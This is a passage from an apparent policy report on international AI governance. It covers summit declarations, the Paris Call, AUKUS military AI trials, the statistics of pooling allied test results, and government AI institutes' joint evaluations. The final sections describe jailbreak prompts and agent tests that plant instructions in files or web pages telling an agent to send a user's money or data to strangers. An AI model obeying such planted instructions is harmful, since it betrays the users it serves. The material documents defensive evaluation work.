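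A fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, put more weight on access to AI and its economic benefits. The summit's voluntary declaration reportedly had more than 80 endorsers, including the United States, Britain and China.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research for governments and does not test models. Neither body covers military uses, so the UN debates frontier models and military AI separately, even where an armed force might use the same model.

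#### A binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The treaty legally binds the states that ratify it once enough have done so for it to enter into force. Parties must have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these include requiring tests before a system is first used and after significant changes.

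The phrase "where appropriate" leaves much to each government's discretion. The convention also excludes matters of national defence and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. A text can be binding without being deep, as Raustiala's distinction would suggest. Many parties could probably comply through laws they already have or were planning, and EU members already had the AI Act.

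The convention's membership also shows that states are slow to take on legal duties, even flexible ones. Eleven other states and the EU helped the Council of Europe's 46 members draft it, but by 11 February 2025, five months after it opened for signature, only twelve states and the EU had signed (Government of Canada, *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The shortfall is smaller than it looks, since EU members do not need to sign separately. On the same day in Paris, 58 states signed a non-binding statement.

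ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) points out that a binding text may also repel states that believe a closed group negotiated it. Such states would have some grounds for that belief here. The drafters included Japan, Mexico and Peru but not China, India or any African country. At the request of the United States, they held the most sensitive talks without the civil society observers.

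#### The Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders reportedly signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, in person and by video, for a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories cite the September call as part of the groundwork for it.

Published lists of who signed differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society bodies, and says the text remains open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out one company, Sakana AI. Yet that evening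 Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted six countries. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the leaders of eight governments attended, and those eight plus France are the nine on the Dutch list. Dutch officials may have mistaken an attendance list for a list of signatories, or three governments may have signed late, so six is the safer count. Bessent took part for the United States, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

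Even the wording of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies between versions. The Élysée and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version has the same sentence without that word. The difference may just be left over from an earlier draft, but verification is the part of the subject governments find hardest to agree on.

The Paris Call covers testing in more detail than the other summit texts. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared standards, tools and methods. They give priority to dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks or the making of biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control over the models. They see a role for the Network in making results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create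 a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results.

The companies' promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits outside testers on its own terms can keep this promise without changing anything. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down models, but only for operations within their control, which would not include copies of an open model that others have downloaded. Everyone commits to comply strictly with standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has little effect in countries where the authorities have done neither.

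Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could supervise models in different ways. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text lacked enforcement power.

| Text | Governments | Notable absences | Legal force | What members accept about testing |
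|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 and the EU | Russia | None | National policies that include testing |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 and the EU | China | None | Work towards shared risk thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 12 and the EU had signed by February 2025 | China, India, Russia | Binding on parties once in force | Tests before first use, where appropriate |
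| Paris summit statement (2025) | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission | US, UK | None | Little beyond recalling earlier summits |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | None excluded | None | The panel reviews research and runs no tests |
| Paris Call (2026) | Six, or nine on the Dutch list | US, China | None | A common framework and published results |

### What changed afterwards

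A government that endorses a declaration and then starts testing models may have planned to test them anyway. The declaration is more likely to deserve credit if it called for something specific that nobody was doing, and someone then did it roughly on time.

The International AI Safety Report meets this standard well. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a global expert panel to write a report on the state of the science. The governments at the summit backed the idea, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chaired the work. The first full edition came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026. Governments previously had no comparable shared account of the risks, and probably no one would have commissioned one without the Bletchley summit.

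The AI institutes are a more mixed case. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, but they would probably have set up something similar anyway. Britain had created a taskforce on frontier AI months before, and in the week of the summit President Biden issued an executive order requiring some companies to give safety data to the government. The summits may well have mattered more to the countries that followed, such as Canada and South Korea, because they gave ministers a date by which to announce something and an existing group of partners to join. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes cooperation between the two countries' institutes as building on the Bletchley Declaration, which is some evidence of influence, though officials also write such phrases out of courtesy.

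The effect of the Seoul commitments is easier to judge, because some companies had published a policy on severe risks before they signed and others had not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, so the promise to publish required little new from them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the time of the deadline in February 2025. The timing strongly suggests that the commitments had an effect, although pressure from customers or European regulators might eventually have produced the same documents. Publishing a policy does not ensure that a company will follow it, and companies can revise their policies.

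Governments did worse than companies at keeping their Seoul commitments. They had undertaken to work on shared risk thresholds in time for February 2025, but Stanciuc observes that in November 2026 the Paris Call still contained no shared risk limits. This is not surprising, because a company can easily write down how it intends to measure a risk, while a government that agrees to a limit might some day have to stop its own companies from releasing a model.

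For military AI, the best evidence comes from five regional consultations that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran in 2025 to prepare for the A Coruña summit. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises what governments said there. Across the regions, states reported new or revised national AI strategies, frameworks for their defence ministries, and better practice in procurement and legal review since 2024. Afina regards this progress as evidence of the "catalytic effect" of sustained regional dialogue.

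That is plausible, since the Hague text had invited states to write such strategies. But the governments were reporting on themselves, at meetings convened by the sponsors of the process. South Korea and Spain, which had both hosted summits, paid for the study. The study also did not compare these governments with states that stayed away. Every defence ministry could see from the war in Ukraine what AI and drones could do, and many would have written a strategy without being invited to. A more informative study would compare ministries with similar armed forces and budgets, some that attended the consultations and some that did not, and record which of them wrote rules on testing and when.

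There is much less public evidence that these texts changed what armed forces do. If a government had delayed a targeting system because it failed a test prompted by the Political Declaration, secrecy would probably keep outsiders from finding out. The lack of known examples therefore doesn't prove that there are none, but it does leave claims of success resting mostly on documents.

#### Do the texts converge?

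Supporters of the broad frameworks can document shared vocabulary more easily than any other effect. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI came up in two speeches in the UN's annual General Debate in 2017 and in about 39 in 2023. But ChatGPT was released between those years, and it probably contributed more to the increase than any declaration did.

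*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on his project at Cambridge, which analysed 1,041 policy documents that international bodies as different as NATO, the African Union and the World Trade Organization had produced over a decade. Turbov found that these bodies had similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, data protection, security cooperation and help for workers whose jobs change. He had expected the rivalry between the United States and China to have split them.

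The bodies differ over methods. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC emphasises having officials approve a system before it is used, while the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine, contest and correct a decision. That seems generous, since someone who learns that a computer rejected her loan application, but not why, would struggle to contest the decision. Such loose equivalence would also be of little use for comparing test results.

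Turbov argues that the convergence came from shared challenges, not coordinated negotiation. He considers it more durable because it does not depend on governments staying on good terms. If he is right, the documents would look much the same without any summits, so we can't use their similarity to judge whether earlier texts worked.

The bodies may not have reached their positions so independently. Turbov notes that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had no binding force in 2019 but later became a baseline that the G20 endorsed and national strategies cite. Officials who have to write an AI policy quickly will naturally start from one that other governments have accepted. This would be a real but modest effect of a broad text, and it might spare two governments an argument about definitions when they later design a test. However, the study covers what institutions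 wrote, so it cannot show whether anybody tested a system more carefully.

### Repetition and reach

Critics complain that the texts mostly repeat one another, and there is plenty of evidence for this. The 2025 Paris statement refers to Bletchley and Seoul, endorses plans for the UN panel and dialogue, and calls on everyone to avoid duplication. The 2026 Paris Call cites five earlier initiatives. According to ABC Color, the French presidency claimed that the Call was the first text to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, but sixteen companies had made commitments in Seoul two years earlier, and the Call itself mentions them. Each new text also takes up time that officials might have spent carrying out the last one.

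Membership figures can also exaggerate how many states take part. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* similarly finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant efforts. It also reports that the Global Partnership on AI, whose launch Canada and France led in 2020, grew to 29 members but suffered from the two countries' dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate. In 2024 the partnership's members decided to integrate it more closely with the OECD.

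Countries can appear to agree while agreeing on little. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China. A separate group of supporters then formed around each resolution. The United States and Morocco led one group with about 70 countries, and China and Zambia led the other with about 80. Membership tended to divide between richer and poorer countries.

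Defenders reply that broad agreements include states that no small group would admit. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the 2025 Paris statement, and it attended the 2026 meeting in Geneva. Russia also attended, although it had voted against holding the meeting. No group of allies would share test data with either country, but officials from both have now had to state a position on military AI in front of governments that disagree with them. Afina also found that many states preferred to hold intergovernmental talks at the UN rather than through outside initiatives. Countries that no small group has invited may have a say only in a broad forum.

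This is a good argument, but it depends on the most capable states continuing to take part, because a framework with 60 members can still leave out the country whose models or weapons most need testing. In 2023 the United States and China endorsed both the Hague text on military AI and the Bletchley Declaration. Since then they have seldom backed the same text. The United States, but not China, supported the Seoul Blueprint and signed the Council of Europe convention. China, but not the United States, signed the 2025 Paris statement and voted for resolution 80/58. Both apparently endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and neither seems to have endorsed the A Coruña text or the Paris Call.

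Broad texts may be more useful to states without an AI institute. Such a state gains little from learning that other countries favour rigorous testing, but it could use their results if they were public, comparable and up to date. The repository promised in Paris would provide such results, and Britain, which plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, could ask the signatories how far they have got. Unlike most of the promises above, this one is easy to check, by looking at whether the repository is online and contains recent results.

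## How allied militaries test AI systems together

States that endorsed the Political Declaration agreed to test military AI rigorously, but they did not settle how two countries might test the same system on the same range. Close allies had already begun to work that out. In November 2018, Australia hosted an exercise in which the Five Eyes countries tested software meant to let one operator control 17 uncrewed vehicles. Four of the five countries had supplied parts of it. More than 100 engineers worked on and tested the software, according to *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a study of the agreements the Pentagon could use for such work.

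### The agreements behind a test

Test and evaluation agreements let allied governments test together, lend each other equipment, post staff to each other's facilities and pay to use each other's ranges one test at a time. The British army, for example, has no desert at home in which to test software that finds vehicles in drone footage, but it could test the software in the United States on terms settled in advance. In 2021 the United States had such agreements with Australia, Canada and nine European countries, and it also ran a joint programme with the other Five Eyes members.

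Stanley-Lockman found no other kind of international agreement that allows payment by the test. She thinks this arrangement could be quicker than building a joint facility because governments would not have to agree on a shared budget. A single arrangement can also cover several test periods over some years, which suits software that changes between tests.

Japan, South Korea and India had none of these agreements, so the United States could use their terms in the Indo-Pacific only with Australia and New Zealand. A month after the study came out, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers AI and other advanced technologies. All three members already belonged to the Five Eyes programme, so AUKUS deepened cooperation among countries that already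 had good access but did little for those without it. Japan has joined at least one AUKUS trial, in 2025, which involved sending instructions by sound to a large underwater vehicle.

Militaries can get access to a partner's test range more easily than to its data. Some American procurement agreements allow for annexes that list the technologies on which two governments may exchange classified research. The United States and Israel signed one in 1970 that included methods of developing software and testing new technology. Partners can start with harmless subjects and add sensitive ones later. But an annex doesn't require either government to share anything, so one that distrusts its partner can sign and still withhold its research.

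Governments can also share only the data they own. Most American defence contracts in 2021 left data rights with the contractor, so the Pentagon might agree to give Britain a drone's flight records and then need the manufacturer's permission. AI complicates ownership further because test data can also be used for training. If an Australian company keeps the images from a joint trial, it can train its next product on them. The partners therefore need to decide before the trial starts who may keep the data and whether anyone may train on it.

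Officials must then approve the release of anything secret. A British officer with a full security clearance still cannot read an American report marked for Americans only. For an AI test, officials may need to decide separately whether to release the sensor data, the model and the results. These decisions overlap, because sharing a model may also share some of its training data, which a skilled attacker can sometimes recover.

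Allies can use technical methods to share less data. In federated learning, each country trains the model on its own computers and sends back the changes to the model but not the data. Stanley-Lockman cites an estimate that this takes about ten times as much computing as training on data in one place, and she recommends it only for narrow priorities. Partners can also train on synthetic data, which imitates the structure of real sensor data without revealing its actual characteristics.

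Sending a robotic vehicle or its software to an ally counts as an export. AUKUS has made the most visible progress in easing these export controls. Since September 2024, American rules have let approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange many defence goods without individual licences, though a list of technologies remains excluded. In May 2026 the three defence ministers supported narrowing that list, according to the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*.

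### What the AUKUS partners have tried

The partners held their first trial of AI and autonomy in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England, using drones to find and track military vehicles. Janes lists two types of drone, the Blue Bear Ghost and the Insitu CT220, along with a Viking ground robot, British armoured vehicles and an Eastern Bloc troop carrier, which presumably played the enemy. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) claims that the teams were the first in the world to retrain models while the drones were in the air and to move models between the drones of different countries. Running a partner's model can be difficult because the aircraft's computer must be able to run it and the camera must supply images in a form it can use.

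The second trial, in South Australia in late 2023, looks more like a proper test. Britain and the United States brought unarmed robotic ground vehicles, and Australian scientists attacked them with jamming, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024), the partners tested whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to the network. This was a sensible division of labour, since the attackers did not come from the countries that had supplied the vehicles. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions "a large number of missions" but not how many the vehicles completed.

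In early 2024, drones from all three AUKUS countries flew together at the American exercise Project Convergence, while a joint team on the ground retrained the AI and loaded it onto the aircraft. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy targets". The Australian Department of Defence (2024) describes the same strikes as simulated. It also quotes Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's head of trusted AI, who said the partners were no longer training systems solely on American operational data. The broader training data may matter more than the joint flights, because a model trained only on American footage could struggle with landscapes and equipment that American forces seldom film.

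The trial closest to a comparative evaluation used algorithms that the three countries had jointly developed to analyse sound from sonobuoys, floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines. An Australian P-8A patrol aircraft carried the algorithms during Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), Michael Moore, the Australian project lead, said the teams had tested new versions against each other. His colleague Captain Adam Allica said the models let crews find adversaries more quickly than human operators could alone. The department did not publish the measurement behind that claim. Readers also cannot tell from the public account whether a version that finds more submarines raises more false alarms, for example by mistaking whales for submarines.

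| Trial | Systems | What the partners exchanged | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upavon, April 2023 | Drones, a ground robot, armoured vehicles | AI models | Finding and tracking targets |
| South Australia, late 2023 | British and American robotic vehicles | Australian attacks on partners' vehicles | Mission completion and network links |
| Project Convergence, early 2024 | Drones from all three countries | Data, control, retrained models | Target detection for simulated strikes |
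| Jervis Bay and US coast, October 2024 | Uncrewed maritime systems | Remote control of each other's systems | Joint operation at long range |
| Talisman Sabre, July 2025 | Australian P-8A aircraft | Joint algorithms and sonobuoy data | Versions of the algorithms against each other |
| Salisbury Plain, March 2026 | Drones and a shared command hub | Mission and sensor data | Whether national systems work together |
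| San Diego, October 2026 | More than 40 technologies | Communications and command systems | Crewed and uncrewed systems operating together |

The public evidence on these tests consists of government announcements and press reports, which give no detection rates, false alarm rates or counts of missed targets. The three governments may well have fuller reports, and they have good reason to keep them secret, since knowing how often the P-8A's algorithms fail would help an enemy submarine captain. For the San Diego exercise, The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems* notes that the US Navy neither identified the technologies nor gave a date for sharing results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* is more open about vehicle numbers, listing thirteen uncrewed surface vehicles, four underwater gliders and two practice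 targets that Britain contributed to the hunt for submarines.

Most of the trials also seem to have tested whether systems could work together, which doesn't show whether the AI was right. Three drones, for example, can successfully share a mistaken identification.

Bryce Barros makes a related complaint in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a paper for the Australian defence think tank ASPI. He wants the partners to start from a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment could solve it, and experiment only on what remains. He would judge them by performance against agreed requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first use, rather than by the number of demonstrations. AUKUS is doing well on the number of demonstrations, with its maritime exercise testing around 30 capabilities in late 2025 and more than 40 a year later, but outsiders can say little about how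 it is doing on the measures Barros prefers. The partners announced their first "signature project" only in May 2026, for sensors and other equipment on underwater vehicles, with delivery due to start in 2027.

### Larger groups: NATO and the AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon's AI centre founded the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020. By the following year it had sixteen members, including Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, as well as Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO. Stanley-Lockman attributes this breadth to the lack of a formal agreement to negotiate. The early meetings dealt with responsible use, policy and staffing much more than with exchanging data. That makes the partnership shallow, but it gave the United States a place to discuss military AI with Asian allies that had no test agreement. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office, and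 it is unclear whether the partnership still meets.

NATO's standards office already maintains agreements on image formats and data links, and Stanley-Lockman suggests that it could also set AI requirements specific to war, such as how robust a system must be for a given operation. She found that countries have more trouble implementing NATO standards than agreeing on them, so the same may be true of AI requirements.

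In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers created a Data and AI Review Board, whose members the allies nominate. The board soon began work on a certification standard that would let governments and companies check an AI project against NATO's principles of responsible use, which include lawfulness and reliability. Separately, DIANA, NATO's accelerator for new companies, recruited a network of test centres, which had grown to more than 180 in 28 countries by 2024. Most are existing laboratories and ranges that young companies can use. When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it still listed an alliance-wide system for testing AI among its goals.

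| Arrangement | Members | Purpose | Depth | Still active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Partnership for Defense | 16 in 2021 | Comparing policies and practice | Shallow, with no negotiated duties | Unclear |
| NATO review board and certification | All NATO allies | A common check on responsible use | Moderate if allies apply it; no need to show one another their systems | Active in 2024, unclear since |
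| NATO-linked test centres | 28 countries in 2024 | Facilities for new companies | Shared facilities, little shared data | DIANA ran a programme for companies in 2026 |
| AUKUS work on AI | 3 | Joint development and trials | Deep, with shared models, data and control | Yes, with trials in October 2026 |

The smallest group in the table shares the most, as the theory of clubs would suggest, but size can't be the whole explanation. When the United States and Singapore agreed in 2019 to work together on military AI, there were only two of them, yet they chose disaster relief, which hardly anyone objects to. The AUKUS countries had shared intelligence for decades before they exchanged any models, and they had a common interest in hunting submarines. Their many common interests probably explain the depth of their cooperation better than the size of the group does.

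### When allies can add their results together

Pooling results is one of the main attractions of joint testing, because evidence about rare failures is expensive to collect alone. Suppose one ally runs a target-recognition system 1,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so the ally can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. If three allies each run 1,000 clean trials of the same system, they can use (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ instead, which lowers the bound to about 0.1 per cent.

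The calculation treats all 3,000 trials as having the same failure rate. That is true only if the allies tested the same version of the system, in the same conditions, with the same definition of failure.

If Britain now tests over farmland, the United States over desert and Australia over eucalyptus forest, again with no failures, the bound of 0.1 per cent applies only to the average failure rate across the three terrains, weighted equally. If the system never failed over farmland or desert but failed 0.3 per cent of the time over forest, the allies would still have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. In a forest war, only the Australian trials would be directly relevant, and the bound would return to 0.3 per cent. The trials would provide no bound for a war in the snow.

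A different scoring rule can do more damage. Suppose the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank in 0.5 per cent of trials, and human operators catch nine of every ten mistakes. Australia counts every mistake as a failure, while Britain and the United States count only those that the operator accepts. If each country ran 1,000 trials, Australia would record five failures on average and the other two would record half a failure each. The combined rate would be six in 3,000, or 0.2 per cent, which matches neither the error rate of the software alone (0.5 per cent) nor that of the software and operator together (0.05 per cent). If all three used the lenient rule, they would have a 22 per cent chance of recording no failures. They might then announce an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, and a partner who took it to describe the software alone would underestimate its error rate by a factor of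 five.

An update between trials has a similar effect. If Britain tested the old version and the other two tested the new one, the new version has only 2,000 clean trials and a bound of 0.15 per cent. The British trials count towards that total only if somebody can show that the update did not affect what they measured.

Even within one country, 1,000 images may not amount to 1,000 trials. Suppose they came from 20 flights with 50 images each. Images from the same flight share the same light, weather and vehicles, so the software may get all 50 right or all 50 wrong. In the worst case the ally effectively has 20 trials, and its bound is about 14 per cent.

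Allies have good reasons both to make their tests alike and to vary them. Stanley-Lockman sees a benefit in variety because a system that behaves predictably on an unfamiliar foreign range gives allies some evidence that it does more than pass American tests. The same trials cannot fully serve both purposes. With 3,000 trials and no failures, three allies can bound the failure rate at 0.1 per cent for one terrain or at 0.3 per cent for each of three. I expect most commanders would want the second, since they rarely know where the next war will be, but the allies have to choose before they start testing.

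### Why a radio is easier

In the summer of 2025, the AUKUS partners compared four Australian and four American atomic clocks at a laboratory in Washington, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. Clocks are easy to compare because both countries define the second the same way. Radios are nearly as simple to test, because a radio either exchanges messages with the ally's radio in the agreed format or does not. Missiles are harder and much more expensive to test, but engineers can use physics to estimate how one would fly at temperatures somewhat higher than those they have tested.

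Machine-learning models are much harder to test. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that small changes in input can alter a model's output, that its behaviour depends on its training data in complex ways, and that it may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no clear meaning. Testers therefore cannot try every input or safely assume that their results will hold for inputs they haven't tried.

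Frequent changes add to the problem. At Upavon the partners retrained models in flight, so the models had changed slightly by the time the aircraft landed. This is useful in combat, where the enemy changes too, but it makes it hard for an ally to know which version the test results describe. Retraining on local data makes the versions differ even more. If Australia retrains the submarine-hunting algorithms on sounds from warm, shallow water and Britain retrains them on sounds from the North Atlantic, the two countries will soon be using different models under the same name.

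Differences in national rules on the use of force also complicate joint tests of AI systems, a problem that radio tests don't have. Stanley-Lockman warns that a coalition could field systems that some members cannot use, because the designers relied on one country's law and doctrine. Britain and Australia, for example, are parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but the United States is not. If software recommends a group of six vehicles for attack, one country might let an officer approve the group, while another requires the officer to check each vehicle. The second country would then learn rather little from the first's trials about how many mistakes its own officers would catch or how long they would take.

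The Pentagon's guidebook proposes that testers join a project early, while developers are still choosing the data and refining the model, and keep testing as it changes. They should examine the datasets as well as the finished system. They should also help write the requirements, so that these are specific enough to test. For example, a team can test whether software finds 95 per cent of tanks at two kilometres in daylight, but not whether it is "reliable". American, Chinese, Indian and European experts have also drafted test practices, outside any alliance.

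Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has some property, can supplement physical trials. A proof might establish that a drone's control software will never send it outside a set boundary, whatever the recognition model outputs, but not that the model will recognise every tank. The guidebook also includes runtime assurance, in which a simpler and more trustworthy component monitors the system in use and takes over if the system exceeds safe limits. It calls for testers to study the operators as well, including whether they trust the machine about as much as its performance warrants.

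US Department of Defense officials wrote this guidance for American government test teams and left most of the problems of generative AI to later editions. Allies could adopt much of it, but involving them early in each other's testing would be a big step, because a foreign tester who joins at the start sees the training data, the abandoned designs and the early failures. A government can keep these to itself if it invites its allies only to the final trial.

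## How the network of government AI institutes ran its joint tests

Civilian AI institutes have published more than 150 pages on their joint tests, including pass rates, disputes over grading and several of their own mistakes, while the AUKUS partners have published almost no figures from their trials. The institutes had less to keep secret because they were testing general-purpose models rather than submarine detectors. They also cared more about how to test than about which model did best.

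### Ten members and no powers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST, the American standards agency, credits its own AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with founding the Network (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, the month the Network changed its name and focus. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is coordinating the work in 2026.

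NIST describes American participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is not a member and is unlikely to join on those terms.

Nothing the members have published gives the Network any power over companies or its own members. It cannot demand a model, delay a release or require an institute to join a test. Its joint tests have used models that anyone could download and a few closed models that the institutes could presumably access as ordinary customers. The members have therefore shared methods, test data and results with little confidential information at risk. Britain and the United States examine some unreleased models, but under their own arrangements with the developers.

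| Exercise | Models tested | Material | Leaders | Members missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks | Singapore, UK, US | The other seven have no documented role |
| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, plus cyber tests | Singapore, Japan, UK | The US, apart from some comments |
| July 2025, agents | Four anonymous models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 cyber tasks | Singapore, UK | The US |

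### The pilot and the language test

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a model from Meta on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Americans ran one benchmark in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The other members gave "input", but the published account does not name them. The institutes also learned that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", wording they repeated later.

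The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. Singapore and Japan led it, and Britain led a smaller strand on cybersecurity, for which France supplied an internal benchmark. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants and omits the United States. The only American involvement Adan and colleagues found was a record of comments on the cyber analysis. Australia drew its experts from five outside organisations, including a university institute and a security company, so a government can contribute without employing a large team of testers.

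*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its rules. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 translations. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, including the original, and speakers of each language decided whether the answers were acceptable. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

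On average, the graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Other languages mostly scored slightly below English, though never by more than about 10 to 15 points. The models did worst at resisting jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, the graders accepted only about half the answers from at least one of the models. But on privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

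A judge model graded the same answers. It disagreed with the human graders in more than 5 per cent of cases in six languages, and in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model being tested explained what the test would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge model accepted this because of the warning, but the human graders thought the details encouraged the user to go ahead.

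### How the agent test worked

The third exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read a file or send an email, and can take several steps without asking its user. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine institutes ran the tests.

The institutes first chose the tasks. Few public tests of agents existed in 2025, so they drew on seven public collections and adapted some questions written for chatbots, rewording "how can I do this" as "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. The final set had 156 tasks.

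In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In another 38, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The last 25 were harmless requests that a careless agent could handle badly, such as a request to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. The institutes also assembled 132 simulated tools, so that an agent could, for example, make a transfer without moving real money.

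Next, the institutes translated everything into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, which produced about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives about 1,500 and 1,200, perhaps because it includes the English originals.) Tools are computer code, which is harder to translate than a question. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the tool's records, the agent will search for a name that isn't there. Such mismatches caused some tools to fail, and the institutes could not test every translated function.

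Singapore then ran two agents on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform, once for each task and language. Model A was a larger closed model, and Model B was a smaller one that anyone could download. Singapore sent the other institutes a record of each run containing the request, every use of a tool, the agent's stated reasoning and its final answer.

Each institute labelled the records in one to three languages, following a guide that Singapore had written. Besides passes and failures, the graders noted whether the agent had replied in the right language, invented facts or contradicted itself. Two judge models, C and D, labelled the same records. Singapore kept the models' verdicts off the graders' main sheet because participants in the previous exercise had worried about being influenced.

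#### Results

Model A passed about 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 per cent. Model B passed 14 to 35 per cent and averaged 23 per cent. In the February exercise, the best scores for particular kinds of harm had reached about 99 per cent. Agents may well be harder to make safe than chatbots, but the two exercises used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much.

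An agent could also fail a task without doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the tools, so a pass rate of 46 per cent doesn't mean that the agent did harm in the other 54 per cent of tasks. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. French testers recommended reporting each kind of task separately for this reason.

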